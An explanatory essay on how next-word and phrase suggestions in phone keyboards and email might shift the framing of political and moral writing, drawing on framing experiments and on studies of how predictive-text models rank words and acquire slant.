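# How next-word suggestions affect framing in political and moral writing

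## What are frames and next-word suggestions?

Someone typing on a phone has written "Congress should repeal the" and is about to name the US federal tax on the property people leave when they die. The writer could call it the "estate tax", which is its name in the law, or the "death tax", which many of its opponents prefer. Three buttons above the keyboard show words that the phone's software predicts are likely to come next. If "estate" is one of these suggestions and "death" isn't, the writer can enter "estate" with one tap but would have to type out "death".

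Phones, email programs and word processors suggest words as people write, including when they write about politics and morals. Finding out whether these suggestions change how people word such subjects requires research from two fields. Psychologists and political communication researchers run experiments on how wording changes judgement, while researchers in human-computer interaction run experiments on what people write when a machine suggests words. Combining their results requires fairly strict definitions of a frame and a suggestion.

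### Frame and stance

A frame is a way of wording or presenting a matter that emphasizes some aspects and leaves others out. De Vreese and Lecheler point out in *Framing Theory* that scholars have never agreed on a single definition, but they and many others cite the one that the communication scholar Entman (1993) gives in *Framing*. He defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient (noticeable, meaningful or memorable) in a text, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral evaluation or a remedy. In his example, American news coverage that used the Cold War frame presented foreign civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other side. A single sentence can perform several of these four functions,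 though many sentences perform none.

Entman considered what a frame omits as important as what it includes. He noted that before the 1991 Gulf War, American elites debated whether to attack Iraq at once or try sanctions first, and tacitly left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. A reader could follow coverage of that real dispute without ever encountering negotiation as an option. Next-word suggestions above a keyboard are somewhat similar, since they show three words and leave out all the others.

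A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by how an issue is presented. Researchers produce such effects in two ways. In equivalence framing, they describe the same facts in different words. The standard example, which Entman retells, is the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Some participants read that under one programme "200 people will be saved", and others read that "400 people will die". The outcome is the same, but the wording reversed the majority's choice between that programme and a riskier one. In emphasis framing, researchers stress different considerations about one issue. Druckman (2001) gives the example of a Ku Klux Klan rally, which a writer can present as a matter of free speech or of public safety. The two versions carry different information, so a reader who responds differently to them is not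 necessarily inconsistent.

The names "estate tax" and "death tax" fall somewhere between these types. Both refer to the same law, as equivalence framing requires. But "estate" draws attention to the property, and perhaps to large fortunes, while "death" draws attention to when the tax is paid, and a reader could reasonably treat those as different considerations.

Stance is the side a text takes on an issue, as distinct from the words in which it discusses the issue. A text can keep its stance while its frame changes:

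- Congress should repeal the estate tax.
- Congress should repeal the death tax.

Both sentences express the view that the tax should be abolished. Writers can also agree on a position but give different reasons for it. One might want to keep the tax because it pays for public services, and another because nobody earns an inheritance. A researcher who sorted these texts into "for" and "against" would record no difference within either pair.

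In practice, stance and frame tend to be correlated. "Congress should keep the death tax" is a possible but unlikely sentence. De Vreese and Lecheler add that frames with a valence, meaning those that are positive or negative, can shift support for a policy, whereas neutral frames may change only how people interpret the issue. A suggestion that alters a frame therefore might or might not alter a stance, so an experiment has to measure the two separately.

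McLeod, Choung and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating a Diverse Paradigm*, distinguish four levels of framing: the words that describe a concept, the sentences that assert something, the arguments built from those sentences, and the narrative of the whole message. In their review of framing experiments published between 1994 and 2019, 74% of those in political communication treated the frame as a property of the whole message. Most of the evidence on framing is therefore about whole messages, while a next-word suggestion operates at the level of single words.

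### The forms a suggestion takes

Word suggestions began as an aid for people with physical disabilities and are now a standard feature of mobile keyboards, according to *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry* (Li and Feit, 2026). They usually appear in a bar above the keys and change with every letter. A next-word suggestion is a single word, usually one of three, that the software offers as the continuation. The same bar also completes words the writer has begun and corrects misspelt ones. The difference matters for framing because once the writer has typed an "e", the bar may offer "estate" or "entire" but not "death". It can offer both "estate" and "death" only after a space, before the writer starts the next word.

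Phrase suggestions offer several words at once, often as grey text at the cursor. On an iPhone, the writer accepts the grey text with the space bar (iDownloadBlog, *How to turn off inline text predictions on your iPhone*), a key people already press after nearly every word. Gmail's version, Smart Compose, is on by default and uses the Tab key (Google, *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*). It also works in Google Docs, where a writer can ignore a suggestion by continuing to type (Google, *Use Smart Compose and Smart Reply*). The suggestion bar shows a few alternatives side by side, so the writer sees there is a choice, while grey text shows a single continuation where the writer's own next words would go.

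The longest suggestions are whole replies. In January 2026, Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* announced Suggested Replies, which use the earlier messages in a conversation to offer a one-click response in a style meant to match the user's own. A reply of this length can express a stance of its own, unlike the word "estate", which fits a sentence on either side of the argument.

### What the model computes

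These forms of suggestion come from a completion model, a language model that continues the text a person has begun. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability, written P(*w* | text so far), to every word *w* in its vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1.

In an invented example, after "Congress should repeal the", a model might give "law" a probability of 0.12, "tax" 0.08, "estate" 0.05 and "death" 0.02, with the remaining 0.73 spread over thousands of other words. To find the probability of a phrase, the model adds the phrase's first word to the text and computes probabilities for the next word. If "tax" has a probability of 0.9 after "death", the probability of "death tax" is 0.02 × 0.9, or 0.018.

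A high number means roughly that the word tended to follow similar text in the material the model learned from, not that the word is fair or accurate. Google Research's *The Machine Intelligence Behind Gboard*, an older description of Google's keyboard, similarly describes a lexicon of the words that exist in a language and a probabilistic grammar of which words are likely to follow which. But widely used terms can carry political frames. Entman, drawing on the sociologist William Gamson, observed that once a term such as "affirmative action" is widely accepted, a speaker who uses another risks losing credibility or not being understood. A model that has learned from common usage will tend to rank the accepted term high, whatever frame comes with it. Google's help page for Smart Compose says that such models "can also reflect human cognitive biases".

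Suggestions can depend on more than the text so far. Apple's *How to use Auto-Correction and predictive text on your iPhone* lists past conversations, writing style and websites visited in Safari among the things that shape the iPhone's predictions, and Gmail also offers personalised suggestions. Two people who type the same five words may therefore see different suggestions. Someone who has often written "death tax" may well be offered "death", and that suggestion would reflect a habit the writer already had.

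### How many people use them

The best current figure for how many people have next-word suggestions is imprecise. In *Synthetic and federated*, Xu and Zhang (2025) write that Google's keyboard, Gboard, uses language models to improve typing for "billions of users", and name next-word prediction among the core features that its small models support. Both work at Google, so this is the company's own statement. The figure counts people who have the keyboard and doesn't measure how many tap the suggested words.

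*When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2026) cites a poll finding that 44% of Americans use predictive text at least somewhat often. The research firm CivicScience ran the poll among people aged 13 and over. Its write-up is undated but presents Gmail's early Smart Reply feature as a marvel, so the figure is probably years old and I would not rely on it. The lack of better data is a long-standing complaint. *RE-AIMing Predictive Text* (Higgs, McCallum and colleagues, 2021) noted that there was little evidence on how much people use text suggestions, in part because companies hold the data.

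It is easier to establish how many people are exposed to next-word suggestions than how many use them. In May 2026, 94% of US adult citizens said they used a smartphone, according to YouGov's *Technology Usage* (2026), and Higgs and colleagues describe predictive text as a default feature of such phones. In an earlier YouGov poll, *Writing and AI* (2025), 74% said they write text messages every day, and 60% said they never use AI tools to help them write. Many of that 60% presumably type on keyboards that run a language model and do not think of it as AI, which suggests that surveys about "AI writing" will miss most use of next-word suggestions.

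### From the model to the reader

A next-word suggestion can change someone's opinion about a tax only through several steps. The model ranks the possible words, and the interface shows a few of them. The writer accepts one or ignores them all. The text may or may not differ from what the writer would have produced alone. Finally, the writer and the reader may change their minds. Higgs and colleagues described a similar path, from the design of a predictive text system through the writer's acceptance and the posted content to the reader's reaction and, over time, to social harm. Evidence for one step does not establish the next.

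With the invented probabilities above, "estate" is only three percentage points ahead of "death", but a bar with three places would show "law", "tax" and "estate" and leave out "death". A small difference in the model can therefore decide whether a writer sees a word. A large difference can also stay hidden, because if both words rank below third place, the bar shows neither, even when the model heavily favours one. So a bias measured inside a model is weak evidence about what people see. Baumler and Daumé make a related point about gender bias, where measures taken from a model's internal workings do not always agree with measures of its behaviour on a task.

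Writers don't have to use the suggestions they see. Fast typists in particular largely ignore them, Li and Feit report in their review of earlier studies, and people who do use suggestions look at the list far more often than they pick from it. Sometimes they don't pick a suggestion even when it is the word they are typing. This is sensible, because selecting a suggestion can take up to three times as long as an ordinary keystroke. Whether writers accept a suggestion also depends on its content. Baumler and Daumé had 414 people write short stories, some of them with up to three single-word suggestions from models set to follow or defy gender stereotypes. Writers overrode the suggestions that defied stereotypes much more often than those that followed them.

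Counting taps doesn't measure the effect of suggestions either. Tapping "estate" saves some effort but doesn't change the text if the writer was going to type it anyway. Writers may also read the suggestions without tapping any. Li and Feit mention people who use them as a spelling reference and then type the word by hand. The effect of suggestions on a text is the difference between what people write with them and what they would have written without them. An experiment can estimate this only by giving some writers no suggestions, or different ones.

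These experiments differ in ways that limit how far each result generalizes. Baumler and Daumé note that the suggestions range from one word to a whole paragraph, and that longer ones may have more influence on the opinions people express. They also suspect that paid participants take less care than ordinary writers to check that a long suggestion matches what they mean, which would inflate the effect. Many of the studies use an opinionated model, which researchers have deliberately set to favour one side of an issue. A strong result with such a model and paragraph-length suggestions shows that influence is possible, but not what effect an ordinary keyboard has when it suggests one word at a time and no one has set it to favour a side. Higgs and colleagues also questioned whether results from set writing tasks hold in everyday use.

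Entman warned that a frame in a text does not guarantee any influence on its audience, because salience depends on what readers already believe as well as on the words. In his example, a reader with strong views on civil liberties might reject compulsory AIDS testing even when a survey presents it purely as a matter of public health. Baumler and Daumé cite an experiment by Biswas and colleagues in which writers' earlier experience with a language model in a language with little training data changed how much they relied on its suggestions in English, but did not make their texts more or less persuasive.

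## How much does wording alone change political and moral judgements?

Psychologists and pollsters measured how wording affects readers decades before phones offered next-word suggestions. In the simplest experiments, they split people at random into two groups, gave each group the same question or text except for a word or phrase, and compared the answers. Some changes shifted answers by 40 percentage points or more, while others had no detectable effect.

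### Lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that threatened 600 people. In one group of 152 students, 72% chose a programme that would save 200 people for certain over a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In another group of 155, only 22% chose the certain programme when the same two options were described in terms of deaths.

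Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life counts for a little less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of saving *x* lives is the square root of *x*. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 14.1, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth about 8.2, so the certain programme looks better. When the outcomes are framed as losses, 400 certain deaths are worth −20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths is worth about −16.3, so the gamble looks less bad. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities and gives losses more weight than gains, but neither changes the order here.

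Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the problem in 36 samples, 11 of them from outside the United States. The effect reappeared at about half its original size, with a Cohen's *d* of 0.60, against 1.13 in the original study. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The gap between the groups shrank from 50 percentage points to at most 29. Whether people took part in the United States or elsewhere, online or in a laboratory, made no detectable difference.

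A single suggested word could hardly produce this frame. A writer who has typed "200 people will" has already chosen the number of survivors, so ending the sentence with "die" would make it false. Changing the frame takes a whole clause, which only a phrase suggestion could supply.

Describing the same outcome in positive or negative terms also affects moral judgements. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), covers 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and finds an average effect of *d* = 0.50. All the experiments come from published articles, and journals tend to prefer positive results, so the true average is probably lower, as it was for the disease problem.

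### Forbidding and not allowing

In a survey that Donald Rugg published in 1941, some Americans were asked whether their country should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. Klein and colleagues report that 62% opposed allowing the speeches but only 46% supported forbidding them. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, which reports three experiments in Polish, gives Rugg's figures as 75% and 54%, probably because these leave out people with no opinion. Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's textbook figure *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent.

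Klein and colleagues repeated this question too, and report an effect of *d* = 1.96, against 0.65 for the original. The new figure looks doubtful because it implies a gap of about 70 percentage points, more than four times the 16 points they quote from Rugg. The calculation may have compared "yes" and "no" answers without reversing them for the "forbid" question. If so, a sample in which everyone tolerated such speeches would show the largest possible effect even though the wording made no difference, because everyone would answer "yes" to allowing them and "no" to forbidding them. The article doesn't give the percentages needed to check this.

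Other experiments provide better evidence for the asymmetry and its cause. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, attribute it to indifferent people, who don't want to forbid the speeches or endorse them by allowing them. They therefore answer "no" to either question, and a pollster counts them as tolerant when the question is about forbidding and intolerant when it is about allowing. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this explanation.

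The choice of verb may also affect how people respond to the arguments they read next. In the Polish experiments, a total of 655 participants gave their view on either forbidding or allowing something, such as barbecues in public parks, and then read arguments on both sides. Those asked about forbidding it judged the arguments with less bias towards their own side, and moved further from their original opinion, than those asked about allowing it.

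### "Welfare", "assistance" and "freedom"

In the 1985 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, 64.7% of one group said the country spent too little on "assistance to the poor", while 19.3% of another group said so about "welfare". Smith (1987), in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, compared these results with other polls going back to 1968 and found that support for helping the poor exceeded support for welfare by an average of 39 points. The Shanker Institute's *Why Do Most Americans Support "Assistance To The Poor" But Oppose "Welfare"?* describes the same divide in the 2010 survey. Smith also looked up "welfare" in nine dictionaries and found no negative connotation recorded in any of them, so checking a keyboard's suggestions against a dictionary would not have flagged the word.

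In June 2024, however, YouGov found no significant difference when it asked 1,105 US adult citizens a series of questions about government aid, using "government welfare" for half of them and "government assistance" for the rest. The word "welfare" may put people off less than it did in the 1980s. But YouGov's wording left out "the poor", and sympathy for poor people may account for much of the older gap. With about 550 people in each half, the poll would also usually have missed a difference of less than about six points.

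Adding the word "freedom" to a survey question changed answers by about that much. In 1974, 65.8% of Americans said that a person should "be allowed to speak" against churches and religion in their community, and 71.7% said so when the question read "be allowed the freedom to speak". Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries (*Lack of replication or generalization?*, 2022). They found the effect again in the United States, and also in Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Iceland, France or the United Kingdom.

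Their explanation is that the word changes answers only where freedom is an especially prominent national value, which they gauged partly from the words of national anthems. Eleven countries is a small sample for testing this idea. Still, the result is a warning for anyone evaluating a keyboard sold worldwide, since a word that changes nobody's answer in Denmark may change some people's answers in the United States.

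These word pairs produced a gap of 39 points, a gap of about six points, and no gap that YouGov could detect. Repeating one pair in dozens of samples would not reveal this variation. Monin and Oppenheimer make that point about Klein and colleagues' project in *Commentaries and Rejoinder* (2014), and urge researchers to test several versions of their material before they generalize. Estimating the effect of next-word suggestions would likewise require testing many words on many issues.

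### Crime as a beast or a virus

Replacing one noun can change which policies readers favour. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read a short report about crime in an invented city and propose a remedy. In one experiment, the only difference between the two versions of the report was whether it called crime a "beast" or a "virus" ravaging the city. Of those who read "beast", 71% called for tougher enforcement, such as more police, compared with 54% of those who read "virus", who were more likely to favour social reform. When asked what had influenced them, very few people mentioned the metaphor. Most cited the crime statistics, which were the same in both versions.

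The metaphor had no effect when it came at the end of the report. It seems to work by shaping how people interpret what they read next, so accepting a suggested word in the first sentence could matter more than accepting it in the last.

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. In 2014, Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers ran four experiments that added a version without a metaphor, and found that the choice of metaphor made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that American opinion on crime had shifted since their first studies, and found the effect again with a revised design. The effect is probably real but smaller than the original 17 points, because it varies with the available answers and public opinion.

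### Moral words and moral arguments

In debates about abortion, choosing between "baby" and "fetus" comes close to answering the moral question. In a 2007 study by the political scientists Adam Simon and Jennifer Jerit, people read news reports about the procedure that its opponents named "partial-birth abortion". Those whose report used "baby" were more willing to restrict the procedure than those whose report used "fetus". But the reports used the noun several times. A writer who accepts the suggestion "baby" once and types "fetus" in the next paragraph would expose readers to "baby" much less.

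Moral framing can also change the reasons in an argument. Much of the research on this draws on moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed. It holds that people's moral judgements rest on several distinct concerns:

- care for those who suffer
- fairness
- loyalty to one's group
- respect for authority
- sanctity or purity

In American surveys, liberals give the most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives spread their weight more evenly over all five. The theory's proponents have since revised the list, for example by splitting fairness into equality and proportionality.

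Moral reframing means arguing for a position in terms of the values its opponents hold. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested it in 2013 with messages about the environment. American conservatives usually cared less about the environment than liberals did, but a message about contamination and the purity of nature largely closed the gap. In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), Feinberg and Willer found that conservatives became more supportive of same-sex marriage after reading that gay couples are proud and patriotic Americans. Liberals became more supportive of military spending after reading that the armed forces help poor people and minorities to advance.

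In the same work, Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write arguments persuading conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and only 9% appealed to conservative values. When conservatives wrote arguments persuading liberals to make English the official language, 8% appealed to liberal values. People apparently use their own side's moral vocabulary even when trying to persuade the other side. Suggesting "loyalty" or "tradition" to a liberal writer might therefore introduce an argument that the writer wouldn't have thought of.

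Later tests have mostly supported moral reframing. Christopher Wolsko and colleagues reported in 2016 that patriotic environmental messages made conservatives' views more pro-environmental. In 2018 Jan Voelkel and Feinberg found that attacking Donald Trump as disloyal to the country reduced conservatives' support for him more than attacking him on grounds of fairness. Feinberg or Willer took part in many of these tests. The tests typically measure attitudes straight after reading, so there is less evidence about lasting effects. Because they all change a whole argument, they are better evidence about paragraph-length suggestions than about single words.

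### How large is the average effect?

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) pooled 138 experiments on political framing. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions and negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were small in the more realistic studies, where people encountered competing frames.

By a common convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Suppose that opinions on a political issue follow a bell curve and that the public is evenly split. A medium effect would then put support at about 60% among people who read one frame and 40% among those who read its opposite. A small effect would put it at 54% and 46%. The difference is less obvious between individuals. With a medium effect, a randomly chosen reader of the favourable frame would hold a more favourable opinion than a randomly chosen reader of the opposite frame about 64% of the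 time, compared with 50% by chance.

An eight-point gap could decide a close referendum, but only if half the voters read only one frame and the other half read only its rival. McLeod and colleagues found that most experiments in political communication compare whole messages. Changing one word should usually have a smaller effect, although "welfare" is a clear exception.

Framing has less effect on people with strong prior views. In 2009 Sophie Lecheler, Claes de Vreese and Rune Slothuus compared an issue that people considered important with one they did not. The frame had a large effect on the less important issue and none on the important one. This fits well with Hippler and Schwarz's explanation of the asymmetry between "forbid" and "allow", in which indifferent people produce the asymmetry.

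Frames also have less effect when they compete. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, reports experiments on a plan to limit urban growth and on a hate group's rally. The researchers first had a separate group rate how convincing various frames were. When participants then saw two strong frames on opposite sides, the effects largely cancelled out. A strong frame also had more influence than a weak one, even when participants saw the weak one more often.

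This protection depends on readers seeing both frames. They normally do, because opposing campaigns choose different words. If a widely used keyboard suggested "estate" but never "death", writers might vary their wording less, and readers would then see the competing frame less often. Most framing experiments can't show whether this happens, because the researcher decides which frames people see.

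Framing effects also fade. In a later study, *Dynamic Public Opinion*, Chong and Druckman followed people over time and found that most gave more weight to the latest message they had read because the influence of earlier ones had decayed. People who formed a considered opinion when they first read about the issue had more stable views. For everyone else, seeing a slanted word once probably won't matter for long, but seeing it in every article and message on an issue renews its effect each time.

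### Do the two versions ask the same thing?

The psychologist David Mandel objects that the two versions of the disease problem don't mean the same thing to readers, who take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200 and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, the certain programme is better in the first version than in the second, so it is sensible to choose it only in the first. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, explains that Mandel predicted that adding "exactly" would remove the effect, and in Mandel's own experiment it did. But the blog also reports its own test of the problem with "exactly" added, and the framing effect was still there. Mandel's reading may explain some people's choices, but it doesn't account for the whole effect.

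The objection is stronger for "forbid" and "allow". Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, examined whether the difference in answers arises when people call their attitude to mind or when they turn it into an answer. Her later experiments, in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, suggest that it arises when they turn it into an answer. People with similar attitudes express them differently because saying "yes" to a ban is a stronger statement than saying "no" to permission. If so, the verb changes the recorded answer but not the respondent's opinion, and it might not affect someone who reads an article about a ban without answering a survey question.

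"Welfare" and "the poor" do seem to bring different things to mind. Smith tested a popular explanation, that "welfare" is a code for race, and found little support for it, because racial attitudes were about equally related to spending on "welfare" and to spending on "the poor". Views on taxes were not. In the 1984 survey, people who thought their own taxes were too high tended to oppose spending on welfare, but were slightly more likely than others to support spending on the poor. The link between tax views and welfare was absent in 1985, though Smith found it in most other years. He concluded that "welfare" also brings to mind waste and bureaucracy. The Scholars Strategy Network's *What Americans Think about Poverty and How to Reduce It* adds that both terms "could refer to many things". A voter who wants to help poor people but distrusts the agencies that do it can support spending on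 the poor and oppose spending on welfare without contradiction.

Word choice can carry information even when the facts described are identical. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson showed in 2003 that people are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, and that listeners who hear the phrase infer that it was. Readers who respond to a frame may likewise be making a reasonable guess about what the writer knows or thinks. In their 2024 review of the psychology of framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues ask whether framing effects threaten people's autonomy or are a rational response to differences in content. They regard framing as an unavoidable part of communication.

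So a good part of what researchers call framing effects consists of sensible answers to different questions. Suggested words can still do harm, however. A reader who sees "death tax" can reasonably infer that the writer opposes the tax. If the writer had no view and just accepted the phone's suggestion, that inference is wrong, and the reader can't tell.

### From reading a frame to writing one

Participants in these experiments were given a finished text or question, and couldn't change "welfare" to "assistance" before they answered. A next-word suggestion first affects a writer, who can type something else and usually has a point to make. The gap between "forbid" and "allow" comes from indifferent people, who are among the least likely to write about speeches against democracy.

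The percentages from experiments on readers also don't apply directly to next-word suggestions. Suppose one word raises support for a policy by six points among those who read it, about what "freedom" did in the United States. Suppose also that suggestions lead writers to use that word in 10 of every 100 texts (an invented figure) where they would otherwise have chosen a neutral one. Averaged over the readers of all 100 texts, support rises by only 0.6 points. The average would be larger if the effect built up with repeated reading, and smaller if readers also saw the rival word. Experiments on readers can't measure how often suggestions change the word used, which depends on what the model offers and what writers accept. They also can't show whether writing a suggested word changes the writer's own opinion.

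## How does a completion model choose its words, and where does a slant enter?

To suggest a word, a keyboard's software scores the words in its vocabulary, removes any that don't match the letters typed so far or that the company has blocked, and shows the few that rank highest. A slant may start in the texts the model learned from, and the later steps can enlarge it, cancel it or add another.

### From typed text to displayed suggestion

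Researchers have extracted one of these models from Google's Gboard app, and *Two Models are Better than One* (2022) describes how it works. The model has a dictionary of 9,502 words. From the text so far, it computes a raw score *z* for each word and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

P(*w*) = exp(*z* of *w*) ÷ (sum of exp(*z*) over all 9,502 words)

The ratio between two words' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. A difference of 0.2 gives a split of 55 to 45, and a difference of 2 gives 88 to 12. All words outside the dictionary share a single "unknown" entry, so this model can't suggest a newly coined political term, however many people use it.

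*Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers* (Ouyang, Rybach and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier Google design whose language model predicts each word from only the few words before it. After "repeal the", such a model ranks the candidates in the same order whatever the writer argued two sentences earlier. Developers also prune the vocabulary by hand to remove misspellings, wrong capitals and "other undesired artifacts", so some human judgement affects which words the model can suggest.

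Once the writer types a letter, Gboard ranks the possible completions by combining a score from the language model with a score for where the finger landed, as *Spatial model personalization in Gboard* (2022) explains. Suppose "death" had a probability of 0.02 before the writer typed anything, and all the words beginning with "d" had a combined probability of 0.04. After a clean tap on the D key, the probability of "death" rises to 0.5, and it probably tops the list. Someone who already has "death" in mind sees it suggested after one letter, so a slant in next-word suggestions matters most to people who haven't settled on a word.

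Taps aren't always accurate, though. Ouyang and colleagues cite error rates of 8 to 9% per letter, and on an English keyboard the D key borders the E key. A tap that lands between them fits both "death" and "estate", so the keyboard uses its language model to choose. Autocorrection can even replace a correctly typed word. Ouyang and colleagues imagine a keyboard that turns "you're far" into "you're fat".

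*Gmail Smart Compose* (2019) reports that Gmail's Smart Compose shows its top-ranked continuation only when the model's confidence passes a threshold. This may prevent it from suggesting some contested terms. If usage of two names for a tax splits 55 to 45 and the threshold is 60%, the system shows neither, but it will suggest one side's term if 90% of people use it.

Smart Compose also blends a general model with a personal one, and Google switches personalisation on by default. Suppose the general model gives "death" 45%, and one writer's personal model gives it 90% because they have used "death tax" nine times out of ten. With equal weights, the blend gives "death" 67.5%, so this writer sees "death" where most people see "estate". Gboard users can also remove a suggestion they don't like by holding it down and dragging it to the bin, according to a Google help page.

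### How a 55% majority becomes 64%

Suppose that, of 100 people about to name the tax, 55 would write "estate tax" if left alone and 45 would write "death tax", and that the texts the model learned from have the same split. A system that shows only one suggestion offers "estate" to all 100, because that word ranks first every time. If one in five of the 45 switch, nine people change their word, so the share of "death tax" falls from 45% to 36% and "estate tax" rises from 55% to 64%.

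This can happen even if nobody at the company prefers "estate", because always showing the more common word gives the right prediction for 55 people in 100. A system that picked between the two words at random, in proportion to their use, would be right for only about 50. But it would leave the overall split unchanged, because with the same rate of switching in both directions, about five people would move from "death" to "estate" and about five would move the other way.

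A suggestion bar with three slots can reduce the slant, because if both words appear, neither has the advantage of being the only one offered. Suppose one writer in 20 on each side then switches to the other side's word. The share of "death tax" barely changes, from 45% to 45.5%. But both words have to reach the top three. If only "estate" does, and one in five "death tax" writers switch, the share drops to 36% again.

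If the company then retrains the model on the new texts, the share of "death tax" stays at 36% as long as every new group of 100 still includes 45 people who would write it unaided. Retraining raises the model's estimate for "estate" from 55% to 64%, but the system was already suggesting "estate" to everyone, so its suggestions don't change. The share of "death tax" would lose another fifth each time, falling to 28.8% and then 23%, only if people's own habits came to match the texts, for instance because new writers picked up the name they read most often.

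Even then, a different system with a 60% threshold, which would have shown nothing at 55%, starts to suggest "estate" once it is retrained on the new texts. The suggestion also becomes harder to change. Suppose public opinion shifts and 52% of people would now write "death tax" unaided. If one in five of them still switches, "death tax" appears in only 41.6% of the texts, so the retrained model keeps suggesting "estate". The suggestion changes only when more than 62.5% of people would write "death tax" unaided, since four-fifths of 62.5% is half.

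These figures assume that everyone sees the suggestion and that all the new training text comes from people who saw it. Text from other sources would weaken the loop. The switching rate of one in five is also a guess, and committed opponents of the tax would presumably switch less often than people who just know it by that name.

### Balanced reviews, positive suggestions

A company might hope to avoid a slant by balancing its training texts. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018), in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, tried this with restaurant reviews, where star ratings make the writer's stance easy to measure. Yelp reviews average 3.59 stars out of five, so the researchers trained their model on equal numbers of reviews with each rating, and they did not slant it on purpose. The model picked the three most likely next words, as a phone keyboard does,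 and extended each into a phrase.

To test the suggested phrases, the researchers simulated someone retyping reviews that the model hadn't seen. At a chosen point, they took one of the three suggestions at random and compared it with the next five words of the real review. Three online workers judged each pair, and could say that neither text was more positive. At the beginnings of sentences, the suggestion was more positive in 164 of 263 pairs, or 62%. In mid-sentence, it was more positive in 112 of 184 pairs, not counting another 53 in which neither text was judged more positive.

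Suggestions differed most from low-star reviews at the beginnings of sentences. This fits a model that offers everyone similar pleasant phrases until they have typed enough to steer it. Writers are also likely to be more open to ideas when planning a sentence than when halfway through it, so the slant was strongest where it could change the sentence most.

Arnold and colleagues were not sure why a balanced set of reviews produced positive suggestions. Length can't explain it, because one-star reviews averaged 147 words and five-star reviews 115, so the one-star reviews supplied more text. The researchers suggest that even hostile reviews contain some pleasant phrases, such as "a friend recommended this to me", and that some start with praise before the complaints.

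Ranking might contribute too, though the study didn't test this. If happy customers all call the food "great", while unhappy ones are split among "cold", "bland" and "salty", then "great" ranks first even when the two groups are the same size. In politics, a side that repeats one slogan could gain the same advantage over a side that explains itself in many ways. Balancing the training texts by stance would not remove that advantage.

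Arnold and colleagues repeated the test with 500 single-word suggestions and found no clear difference from the original words. At the start of sentences, the judges usually thought neither word was more positive. This is only partly reassuring about ordinary keyboards, because many likely next words in a restaurant review, such as "food", express no opinion, whereas "death" and "estate" each carry a frame on their own. The study also measured only what the model offers, and a second experiment examined what writers do with slanted phrases.

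### Political wording before and after tuning

Most evidence about the political wording of more recent models comes from whole passages that they write on request. Many of these models are chat models. Developers build a chat model from a base model, which is trained only to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. They then apply instruction tuning, which trains the model further on examples of good answers and often on people's ratings of its own answers.

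A tuned model still computes probabilities for what comes next, but they partly reflect what the raters liked. Suppose a base model gives "illegal immigrants" 55% and "undocumented immigrants" 45%, and raters slightly prefer answers containing the second phrase. If tuning moves six percentage points from the first phrase to the second, "undocumented" becomes the top choice, and a system that shows only one suggestion will show it every time.

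Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, compared 20 chat models and six base models with American politicians. He adapted a method that researchers had used in 2010 to study news outlets. From speeches in Congress between 2010 and 2022, he took 1,000 word pairs that Democrats used much more than Republicans, such as "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and 1,000 that Republicans used much more than Democrats, such as "illegal immigrants" and "tax increases". The models then wrote policy recommendations on 27 topics and comments on 290 public figures.

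For each model, Rozado calculated how far its use of these pairs diverged from each party's, with zero meaning identical frequencies. Rozado then subtracted the Republican figure from the Democratic one, so a negative score means the model's wording is closer to the Democrats'. All 20 chat models had negative scores. The base models leaned the same way, but much less. When Rozado applied the method to a million news articles from 48 outlets, the scores correlated strongly (0.80) with outside ratings of the outlets' politics.

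Part of the lean may come from which phrases are on the lists. Rozado notes that the Democratic list includes everyday terms such as "health insurance" and "domestic violence", while the Republican one includes "fiscal year" and "marine corps". A model that writes plain English about health policy can hardly avoid "health insurance". Most of the phrases also aren't rival names for the same thing, so the result is more about which subjects and considerations a model brings up than about whether it would write "estate tax" or "death tax".

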